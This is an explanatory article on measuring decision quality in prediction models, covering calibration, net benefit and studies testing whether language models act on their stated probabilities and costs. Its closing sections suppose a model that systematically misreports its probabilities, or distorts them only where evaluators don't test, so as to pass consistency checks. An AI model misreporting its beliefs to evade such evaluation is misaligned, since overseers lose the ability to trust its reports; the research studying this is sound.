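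Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% accuracy. Brier scores and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the large gaps between these figures are more reliable than the figures themselves. They say most real deployments involve independent decisions with uncertain thresholds, which would make the popular measures poorly suited to them. A second language model classified the decisions in these papers as overwhelmingly independent, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because the classification required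 more complex reasoning.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still recommend treatment for the wrong ones, because the threshold applies to each patient's predicted probability, not their rank. Suppose Model A sorts the 1,000 people into three groups and is perfectly calibrated, while a copy of it halves every probability.

| People | Of whom ill | Model A's probability | The copy's probability |
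|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 240 | 40 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 660 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The model and its copy rank people identically, so both have an AUC of 0.86. But at a threshold of 10%, the copy leaves the middle group untreated and therefore misses 40 more cases. The total cost rises from 340 to 500, which is worse than Model B, and the net benefit falls from 0.062 to 0.044. Accuracy still rises from 74% to 90% because most people in the middle group are healthy, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy and AUC would choose the copy.

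Probabilities that are too high cause the opposite problem. If a copy kept the same order but gave the lowest group a risk of 12%, it would recommend treating all 1,000 people, at a cost of 900. Calibration errors affect decisions only when they move people across the threshold, so a copy that gave the top group 35% instead of 50% would change no decisions here.

Flores and colleagues reproduced a set of simulated tests that shows the same thing. Four of the tests had an AUC of 0.75, but their net benefits at a 10% threshold ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. The worst one severely underestimated everyone's risk, and treating everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.11. Vickers, Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, mention a comparison of two real models for prostate cancer risk, in which the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was also somewhat miscalibrated.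 A clinician can't work out which model to use from those two facts, but can from a decision curve.

Poor calibration is often fixable. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected them by logistic recalibration, which shifts and stretches the probabilities (on a log-odds scale) to fit the outcomes without changing anyone's rank. At the 10% threshold, the corrected model flagged about 13 more cancers and 105 more benign tumours. When nine unnecessary operations offset one cancer found, these changes almost cancel out, and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, so anyone who judged the model by accuracy would have thought the correction made it much worse, although the value of its decisions barely changed.

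### Referring a case to a person

Many systems can also refer a case to a person instead of deciding it themselves. Suppose that a specialist's review always reaches the right answer and has a loss of 0.6, where a false alarm has a loss of 1. Treating a patient has an expected loss of $1-p$, not treating has $9p$, and referring has 0.6, so referral is best when the risk $p$ is between 6.7% and 40%. For Model A, that range covers the middle group. Referring those 240 people gives a loss of 144, compared with 200 for treating them all, so the model's total loss falls from 340 to 284.

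The choice between the other two actions is hardest at a risk of 10%, where both have an expected loss of 0.9, so a review with a loss above 0.9 would never be worthwhile. The loss assigned to a review should also include the harm from the specialist's own mistakes.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, apply the same idea to classifiers in general, including those that route customer-support requests. They give referral a value of 0, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer $-k$. If a system refers a share $\rho$ of cases and answers the rest with accuracy $\alpha$, its average value per case is

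$$V = (1-\rho)\,\bigl(\alpha - k(1-\alpha)\bigr)$$

An answer with probability $q$ of being right is worth $q - k(1-q)$, so a calibrated system should answer only when its confidence is above $k/(1+k)$, which is 90% when $k = 9$. With that $k$, a system that answers everything and is right 90% of the time has a value of zero, so the company would do just as well without it. A system that would be right only 80% of the time if it answered everything can be worth more. If it refers 40% of cases and gets 98% of the others right, its value is 0.6 × (0.98 − 9 × 0.02) = 0.48.

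Flores and colleagues find that comparing models by accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. According to Sayin and colleagues, it also implicitly treats either error as no worse than handing the case to a person.

Referral also depends on calibration, because the system has to recognise which cases are doubtful. Sayin and colleagues cite earlier findings that the confidence of deep networks is often very unreliable, and report that simple, well-calibrated models can often be worth more than complex ones that are hard to calibrate. In our example, with referral, the copy that halves every probability would send both of the top groups to the specialist, and the total cost would be 294 instead of 500. But if another copy divided every probability by four, the middle group would fall below the referral range and the cost would be 510.

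### What medical guidance recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' preprint, assesses 32 measures for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The first criterion is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that uses the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either measure only statistical performance or correctly account for the harm errors cause. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are ill, meets neither. Accuracy is not proper at a threshold of 10%, which is why the copy with halved probabilities could score higher than the correct model.

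The guidance recommends that every evaluation report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with the share of people who turned out to have the condition, and shows at which risk levels the predictions are inaccurate. The preprint also suggests separate plots for subgroups, since a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for, say, women after menopause.

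Van Calster and colleagues include AUC, even though it ignores costs, because it helps to diagnose a weak model. A low AUC suggests that the developers need better predictors, whereas poor calibration suggests that the model doesn't fit the new setting. They say that no value of AUC makes a model useful, and that good AUC and calibration together do not show that doctors should use it. Flores and colleagues put more weight on Brier scores and log loss, each of which combines ranking and calibration in one number. In the medical guidance, these scores are acceptable but not essential, though according to the preprint they are more useful for comparing models. For someone deciding whether to adopt a single model, separate measures of ranking and calibration are probably more informative, because they show what needs fixing.

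### Objections to net benefit

A net benefit figure applies one cost ratio to everybody, although patients differ. A decision curve covers a range of ratios, so an individual can look up their own. But a hospital that has to choose one model for all its patients needs some kind of average, and net benefit does not average well because it gives each case found the same value at every threshold, even though a patient who minds the side effects of treatment more has a higher threshold and also gains less from treatment when she is ill.

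Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages the loss over a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. This also answers Assel and colleagues (2017), who had criticised the ordinary Brier score for including thresholds that no clinician would consider. The new version is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathrm{clip}(s))^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathrm{clip}(y))^2\bigr]\Bigr)$$

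where $s$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the outcome, and "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. If every plausible threshold is between 5% and 20%, for instance, predictions of 30% and 90% lead to the same decision, so both count as 20%.

The researchers tried this on predictions of breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, but some authorities set this threshold at 1.66% and others at 3%. A model that the researchers had tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four models (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but the lowest loss averaged over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. The averaging assumes that treatment is equally burdensome for ill and healthy people and that a missed case is equally bad for everyone, so it allows patients to differ only in how much they mind the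 treatment.

Another objection is that the size of the difference between models depends on the units. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that one can also calculate a net benefit for the people left untreated, by counting true negatives and subtracting weighted missed cases. The same model is best either way, but the gaps between models change. A beats B by 0.014 on the usual scale and by 0.13 on the other. Both figures represent the same 130 false alarms per 1,000 people, the first in units of cases found and the second in false alarms avoided, so stating the unit removes most of the confusion.

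Liu and colleagues object that a decision curve holds the prevalence constant. Suppose a clinic where only 1% of people are ill adopts Model A, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same (which they may not). For every 1,000 people, it would find nine cases and raise 275 false alarms. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit would be −0.022, worse than treating no one. An evaluator can recalculate the curve for the local prevalence. Liu and colleagues instead measure the range of prevalences and cutoffs over which a model beats both defaults. In one diabetes dataset, the best model by this measure ranked only 23rd by AUC. But the measure counts every part of that range equally, whether the model helps a little or a great deal.

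The most serious objection to net benefit is that it assumes people do what the model recommends. Model A raises 340 alarms to B's 70, and busy clinicians might well ignore some of A's. If they ignored a third of them at random, they would act on 60 true cases and about 167 false alarms. A's net benefit would fall to 0.041, below B's if clinicians followed every one of B's alarms. Clinicians may also treat patients the model doesn't flag. Comparing the model with treating no one then credits it with cases they would have found anyway.

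The calculation can include such responses if someone has measured them. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, extends the usual decision tree so that a patient can receive the care without an alert if it is clinically appropriate. The estimate of the model's value is then lower because it counts only what the model adds to routine care. The study also bases the threshold on how many alerts the service wants to handle, and weighs true alerts against false ones using observed rates of action.

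## Testing whether a model acts on its beliefs and the costs it is given

A language model can make a bad decision in two ways. It may misjudge how likely a patient is to have a disease, or it may estimate this correctly and then choose an action that doesn't suit the costs it was given. These errors need different remedies, but an evaluator can't tell them apart from the action alone, so they also need the model's probability estimate.

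To test whether a model acts on its beliefs and the costs it is given, the evaluator first gives it the evidence and asks for a probability, without mentioning any action. They then give the same evidence with a table of costs in a new conversation and ask for an action. In a single conversation, the model could base its action on the probability it had just written down, which is a different and easier test. The evaluator then compares both answers with the correct probability. For real patients this probability is unknown, because we learn only whether each patient was ill, so evaluators mostly use invented cases in which they set the probability themselves.

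### Splitting regret in two

Sun and colleagues turn this comparison into numbers. Let $p^*$ be the correct probability and $\hat p$ the one the model reports. Let $\hat a$ be the action the model takes, $a^*$ the best action under the correct probability, and $a^{\hat p}$ the action that would be best if the reported probability were right. All expected losses use the correct probability:

$$R_{\text{total}} = L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)$$

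$$R_{\text{belief}} = L(a^{\hat p}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)$$

$$R_{\text{opt}} = L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^{\hat p}, p^*)$$

The first line is ordinary regret, which is the sum of the other two. The second, the belief loss, is the regret the model would have had if it had acted on its reported probability. The third, the optimization residual, is the change in regret from taking the action it actually chose instead.

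For our earlier patient, the correct probability is 30% and the costs are 9 and 1, so the expected loss is 0.7 with testing and 2.7 without it.

| Reported probability | Action taken | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do not test | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | Do not test | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | Test | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Both patients go home untested, with the same regret, but for different reasons. In the first row, the model's risk estimate is wrong, and its decision is sensible given that estimate. In the second, the estimate is right, but the decision doesn't follow from it.

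The third row has a negative residual because the model's action was better than its reported probability would justify. Perhaps the model used a better probability when it chose than when it reported one. Or it may order tests for everybody, which happened to offset the error in its reported probability. The evaluator can check by giving the two errors equal costs, which raises the threshold to 50%. A model that acts on a 30% risk would then stop testing, while one that tests everybody would keep testing.

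A wrong probability causes belief loss only if it falls on the other side of the 10% threshold from the true probability, so a model that reports even 90% for this patient has no belief loss. Sun and colleagues therefore repeat each problem with nine cost tables, whose thresholds run from 10% to 90%. They divide each regret by the largest possible under that table and average the results. On this scale, a model that reported 5% for our patient and always acted on it would have a regret of about 0.04. Positive and negative residuals can cancel in the average, so it also helps to report how often the model's action matches its reported probability.

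### Results on invented cases

Sun and colleagues' benchmark gives the model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. For each possible number of features, the table has 50 rows, and the share with positive outcomes exactly matches the correct probability. These probabilities run from 2% to 98%. The researchers asked for each probability five times, with the rows in different orders, and averaged the answers.

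With no features or one, several models made no mistakes at all when they could reason before answering, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With five features, every model lost something:

| Model and reasoning effort | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
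| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning helped the two GPT models mostly by reducing the residual. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.022 with reasoning and 0.020 without). Gemini 3.5 Flash's actions were somewhat better than its reported probabilities, which makes it a real example of the third row of our patient's table.

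As the threshold rises, a consistent model should switch only once from acting to not acting. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did this for every five-feature case, while Qwen 3.6 did it for only 44.5% of them. In the other cases, no single probability could explain Qwen's choices, regardless of the probability it reported.

To find out why GPT-5.5's actions sometimes differed from those its reported probabilities implied, the researchers gave it those probabilities without the evidence and asked only for the action. With reasoning, it chose the implied action every time, up from 98.4% when it had to work from the evidence. Its few mismatches therefore probably came from acting on a different probability from the one it reported. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87.7% of the time even when given the probability, which suggests that it had trouble weighing the costs or did not fully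 adopt the number.

GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss doubled with reasoning, from 0.014 to 0.029, possibly because of how the correct answer was defined. The models weren't told that only the number of features mattered. A model could reasonably look for past cases that match the new one on every feature, but ten different patterns have exactly two of the five features, so each pattern has only about five of the 50 rows. When Sun and colleagues instead used the share of positive outcomes among exact matches as the standard, the order reversed, and GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss was about 0.011 with reasoning and 0.034 without. Average regret across models fell by a quarter. Some of the measured belief loss may therefore reflect a disagreement over how to read the evidence, even in an invented problem.

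### Better decisions without better beliefs

Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. One version received a reward of $1-(\hat p-p^*)^2$ for its reported probability, and another received 1 minus its normalised regret for its action. A third received the first reward on half its training examples and the second on the other half. The tasks included warning of severe hail and deciding from a clinical note whether to investigate a patient for a respiratory infection. Experts had built probability models for both tasks, so the researchers could calculate correct answers. The table shows how much each kind of training changed regret and belief loss when the researchers asked for probabilities and actions separately.

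| What training rewarded | Hail, total regret | Hail, belief loss | Clinical, total regret | Clinical, belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.024 | −0.125 | −0.025 | −0.079 |
| Actions | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.180 | −0.035 |
| Both | −0.159 | −0.136 | −0.153 | −0.069 |

Rewarding the model for its actions greatly improved its decisions but barely improved its probabilities. Rewarding it for its probabilities had roughly the opposite effect, because its actions did not improve as much as its estimates. When the model stated its probability before choosing an action in the same conversation, training on probabilities cut regret on the hail task by 0.111 instead of 0.024. On the benchmark of invented tables, rewarding actions helped much less (−0.015).

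The researchers suggest that a model trained on actions may learn a shortcut from the evidence to the action. For example, it could learn to issue a warning whenever certain weather conditions appear and the penalty for a false alarm is low, without estimating a probability it could report. They note that the gain on the hail task shrank to 0.032 when the model had to state a probability first. But the untrained model also did better in that format, so there was less room to improve.

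The possible shortcut extended beyond yes-or-no choices. When the researchers let the model defer in the clinical task, the model trained on actions still had 0.123 less regret than the untrained one. This may be enough for someone who only needs good actions, but a clinician who wants to check the estimate behind a recommendation, or apply her patient's own cost ratio to it, also needs the model's probabilities to be good.

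### When it is better not to answer

Evaluators can also test whether a model responds to penalties by letting it decline to answer, which doesn't require a correct probability for each case. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. As with referring cases to a person, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 91% when the penalty is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

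The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. At a penalty of 10, an answer with that chance of being right has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.3, or about −2.6. Across penalties of 10 and above, the model's decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer had almost no effect.

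Wang and colleagues then applied the correct rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The scores support this, but the models' confidence was also far too high on these questions. Even with the rule imposed, all ten models scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. In the terms used above, most of GPT-5-mini's loss was a residual, and some of it was belief loss.

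Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about consistency in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half of them. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it did not. If it declined, it earned and lost nothing.

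All the models were overconfident, and their predicted success rates stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. Some still learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues judge the choices approximately rational given the models' stated chances of success, and blame the poor decisions on overconfidence.

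The two studies probably disagree partly because they define consistency differently. With equal stakes, a model that cares only about expected profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. Barkan and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that best fitted each model's own choices, separately for each level of accumulated profit, and found that it predicted nearly all of them. A model that accepts only contracts with a chance above 70% still counts as rational, on the assumption that losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. By the same measure, a model that accepted every contract would fit a threshold of zero perfectly. Models that never abstain could therefore do well on this part of the contract test and badly on the exam.

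The contract experiments also never varied the stakes. A model that always declined when its confidence was below 70% would look rational in them, but would choose badly if the penalty rose to 10. The experiments therefore show that choices follow stated confidence, but not that they respond to costs.

The tasks differ too. The contract prompt told models to decline anything they weren't confident about and reminded them of past failures, and each model gave its estimate immediately before deciding. Exam questions are meant to be answered, and models have been trained extensively to answer them. Some models declined half the contracts, which is hard to explain by the measure alone.

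Differences between the models are harder to rule out, because the main exam results include no Claude models, and those improved most on the contracts. Reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because it was off in the contract experiments and on for two of the exam models that hardly ever abstained. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that some newer models can follow a stated cost table almost perfectly when they only have to label a case. One could separate the explanations by offering the same models contracts with penalties from $1 to $100 and comparing their choices with the thresholds those penalties imply.

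### Testing without assuming any costs

Evaluators often have no stated costs to compare a model's choices with. A model that advises on a diagnosis may weigh errors in its own way, and the evaluator would have to estimate those costs from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that two checks are possible without estimating the costs.

The first is that the reported probability should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses to choose its action. Suppose a model reports a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them are ill, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It diagnoses the disease in 50 patients, of whom 15 are ill, and rules it out in the other 50, of whom five are ill. No cost table can explain this difference, because the model gave all 100 patients the same risk. If it were choosing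 at random among them, the two groups would tend to have equal numbers of ill patients. Its actions therefore reflect information about who is ill that its reported probabilities leave out.

The other check is that actions should shift in the right direction as the reported probability rises. With only two actions, the model should choose treatment more often at higher risks. When there are more, let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with reported probability $p$ in which the model chooses action $a$, and let $d_a$ be how much better that action is if the patient is ill than if she is healthy. For any $p < p'$, a consistent model should satisfy

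$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

The evaluator doesn't know the values of $d_a$, so they search for any set of values that makes this true at every level of reported risk. The model fails if no such set exists.

Both checks allow for some randomness in choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both exactly when its behaviour could have come from a decision maker who believed the reported probabilities and chose better actions more often than worse ones, though not always.

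The researchers applied the checks to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease, diabetes and the causes of fever or crying in children, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check. The researchers measured how much information the reported probabilities left out by predicting who was ill from the probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek, the averages are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. Only Llama clearly failed the second check, and only on the fever cases.

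### Asking sixteen questions about one case

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which put the same trade-off to models as a threshold, a cost rule and a bet, treats every answer as a noisy measurement of one underlying belief. For each of 500 cases in three subjects, it collected 16 answers, including a stated probability and 13 decisions. One subject was whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and another was whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. A statistical model then estimated a single number $z$ for each case, between 0 and 1, and used it to predict answers it had not seen. For decision $j$, the probability of acting is

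$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The language model is equally likely to act or not when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, which gives its effective threshold for that wording.

For the most capable models, this one number ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the study plots, also stayed close to the thresholds in its instructions under all three wordings. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. Their answers still rose and fell together, so one can think of them as having beliefs that they express poorly in numbers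 and actions.

The study also had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This complicates tests that ask for probabilities and actions in separate conversations. If a model arrives at 8% in one conversation and 14% in the other, its reported probability and its action may disagree at a threshold of 10%, even though each conversation was consistent. Repeating both questions several times shows how much of a mismatch comes from this variation.

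### Teaching models to follow their own beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found much cruder failures in small models that a hospital might run on its own computers. They tested the models on 200 cases from 20 public datasets, using five cost tables and eight ways of describing the costs. In one case, a student has passed none of his courses. Needless academic support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the risk of dropping out is above 9.1%. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response.

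The models' probabilities also changed when the models were given costs, even though the evidence stayed the same. The change was 16 to 24 percentage points larger than random variation would produce. Costs should affect what a model does about a student's risk of dropping out, but not its estimate of that risk.

The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the action that probability implied. Sun and colleagues had instead rewarded agreement with correct probabilities or the best actions. After training on worked calculations, three of the larger models chose actions that contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing costs. Models trained to give short answers were still inconsistent 16%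 to 43% of the time when the whole type of cost description was new. This is a practical concern because users will describe their costs in different ways.

A model should also notice when it can't make a decision because a cost is missing. In some cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as how many minutes the support would take. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified the missing costs, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models, but they then did worse on the complete cases. Most of them did best when one trained model checked for missing costs and another made the decision.

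### Consistency in the service of bad ends

Suppose an insurer tells a model that a missed case costs 1 and a needless test costs 5. The threshold for testing becomes 83%, so a model that sends our patient home with her 30% risk incurs no regret. The model can pass all of these evaluations because they either take the cost table as given or accept any table that fits the model's choices.

Consistency can even make a decision worse. If the model that reports 5% but orders the test were trained to follow its own probabilities, it would learn to send the patient home, and its regret would rise from zero to 2.0. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge in their training study that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy, so it would be unwise to train a model for consistency without also checking its probabilities. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict which of its actions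 will fail is better at its job, but also easier to misuse for a cyberattack, where a failed attempt can lead to discovery.

The tests are still useful because a good cost table doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Once patients and doctors have agreed on a cost ratio, they can use a test with stated costs to check whether the model applies it.

### Whether the model acts on the probability it reports

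All of these methods rely on the probability the model reports, which might have little to do with how it chooses. A meaningless report would not affect total regret, because the formula contains only the action, the costs and the correct probability. It would change only how total regret is divided into belief loss and residual, and therefore what the evaluator thinks needs fixing.

There is fairly good evidence that the probabilities capable models report are informative. A single stated probability predicts most of their other answers, and adding their actions improves predictions only a little. But neither result rules out a systematic distortion. Suppose a model estimates risks correctly and acts on its estimates, but always reports half the true figure. Its reports leave out no information, and its actions shift in the right direction as the reported risk rises, so it passes both of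 the checks that don't require assumptions about costs. If it orders tests whenever it estimates a risk above 10%, an evaluator would see it order them whenever it reports more than 5%. The evaluator would then conclude that it treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless test, when the true ratio is nine.

An evaluator can detect this model by using stated costs and known probabilities. When a patient's true risk is between 10% and 20%, the model reports less than 10% but orders the test anyway, which produces a belief loss and an equal negative residual. A cleverer model could escape detection by distorting its reports only where the distortion doesn't cross a threshold that the evaluator tests. Yamin and colleagues say that their checks would not rule out deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent, and that passing them is closer to failing to disprove the reported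 beliefs than to proving that the model holds them.

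## Inferring a model's preferences from its choices

A hospital can use a language model without telling it how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The model's recommendations will still reflect some weighting of the two errors. The hospital could ask the model how it weighs them, but the answer may not match what the model does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Khurram Yamin, Jingjing Tang, Eric Horvitz and Bryan Wilder instead infer the weighting from the model's decisions, much as an analyst can use the tests a clinician orders to estimate how she weighs the two errors.

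### From decisions to cost ratios

The researchers describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a disease. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and record whether the model diagnoses the disease, rules it out or defers. After doing this for many patients, they look for the preferences that best explain the decisions, using the reported probabilities as the model's beliefs. Without the probabilities, they could not separate the model's preferences from its beliefs.

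Three numbers describe the costs:

$$\ell(a,\theta)=\begin{cases} c_{FP} & \text{if the model diagnoses a healthy patient}\\ c_{FN} & \text{if it rules out the disease in an ill patient}\\ c_{D} & \text{if it defers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At a risk of $p$, diagnosing therefore has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, ruling out has $p\,c_{FN}$, and deferring always has $c_D$.

Suppose a model rules out a disease when it puts the risk below 5%, defers between 5% and 60%, and diagnoses the disease above 60%. At 60%, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss, so $c_D = 0.4\,c_{FP}$, where $c_D$ is the loss from a deferral and $c_{FP}$ is the loss from a false alarm. At 5%, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss, so $0.05\,c_{FN} = c_D$, where $c_{FN}$ is the loss from a missed case. A missed case therefore counts as much as eight false alarms.

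Real models don't switch this cleanly, so the researchers use a multinomial logit model, the same kind of formula that analysts fit to clinicians' choices. If $L(a)$ is the expected loss of action $a$, its probability is

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp(-L(a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-L(a')/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how random the choices are. With $c_{FP}=1$ and the ratios above, a patient at 30% has an expected loss of 0.7 if diagnosed, 2.4 if ruled out and 0.4 if deferred. When $\beta$ is 1, the model would defer 53% of the time, diagnose 39% and rule out 7%.

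Fitting this formula to the recorded decisions recovers only the ratios between costs, because multiplying all three costs and $\beta$ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. If the costs rise tenfold while $\beta$ stays at 1, the model defers for this patient 95% of the time, so high costs cannot be distinguished from steady choices. The researchers therefore fix $\beta$ at 1 and report $c_{FN}/c_{FP}$ and $c_D/c_{FP}$. These ratios don't show whether a model treats medical errors as more serious than, say, spelling errors.

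### Four clinical tasks

The researchers applied the method to the four tasks and four model settings that Yamin and colleagues had used to test reported beliefs. Two tasks used real patient data, one from heart records at Columbia University Medical Center and the other from a US government health survey that includes data on diabetes. The other two tasks used probability models that clinicians had specified, one for whether a child has a fever above a set temperature and one for whether a crying baby has colic.

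The researchers counted how often the model chose the action with the lowest expected loss, given its reported probability and a set of costs. They did this first with the costs they had inferred, then with the costs the model reported when asked directly. They also repeated the decisions with a probability in the prompt and inferred new costs from the results.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Inferred costs | Own probability in prompt | Correct probability in prompt |
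|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs matched its decisions less often than a random pick among the three actions would. All the models reported a higher cost for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Describing the particular patient before asking for the costs made no consistent difference. The match rate rose from 54.8% to 60.4% for Llama and fell from 41.2% to 32.4% for DeepSeek.

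The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-reports because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions they then used to score them. More importantly, the question asked the models what the costs *should* be in a clinical decision support system, not which costs they used. A doctor could honestly say that a missed case should count 20 times as much as a false alarm and also that she doesn't practise that way. The results show that a hospital can't rely on a model's stated costs to predict its decisions, but they are weaker evidence that models misdescribe themselves.

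The 100% for GPT-5 means that one set of cost ratios per task explains every decision the model made when it could see its own probability. These ratios were not inferred from its original decisions.

### When a user states the costs

The researchers next put specific costs in the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. They measured progress towards the user's ratio on a logarithmic scale. If a model's decisions originally imply a ratio of 2 and the user asks for 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there because it is one doubling from each. The researchers counted anything from 80% to 120% of the way as on target, which is quite generous. In this example, that range covers ratios from about 6.1 to 10.6, or decision thresholds from 14% down to 9%.

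Most ratios moved in the right direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to hit the target, and its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and often stopped short of the target. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek the most likely to move the wrong way. Models had more trouble with the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than with the cost of deferral.

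If the inferred costs describe the model's actual preferences, they should also predict how much a prompt will help. For each set of user costs, the researchers calculated how far the total loss should fall if the model kept its reported probabilities but replaced its inferred costs with the user's, and compared this with the actual fall. For prompts that supplied the correct probability, they made the same comparison, this time assuming that the model kept its inferred costs and adopted the supplied probability. They then repeated both predictions using the costs inferred after the prompt.

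| What the prompt supplied | Correlation if only that part changes | Correlation using costs inferred after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The user's costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| The correct probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The 0.56 is the most convincing figure in the table because the researchers inferred the costs behind it before the model saw the new prompt. They take the rise to 0.91 as a sign that most of the remaining error came from models adopting the user's costs imperfectly. They may be right, but some improvement was inevitable because they fitted the later costs to the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

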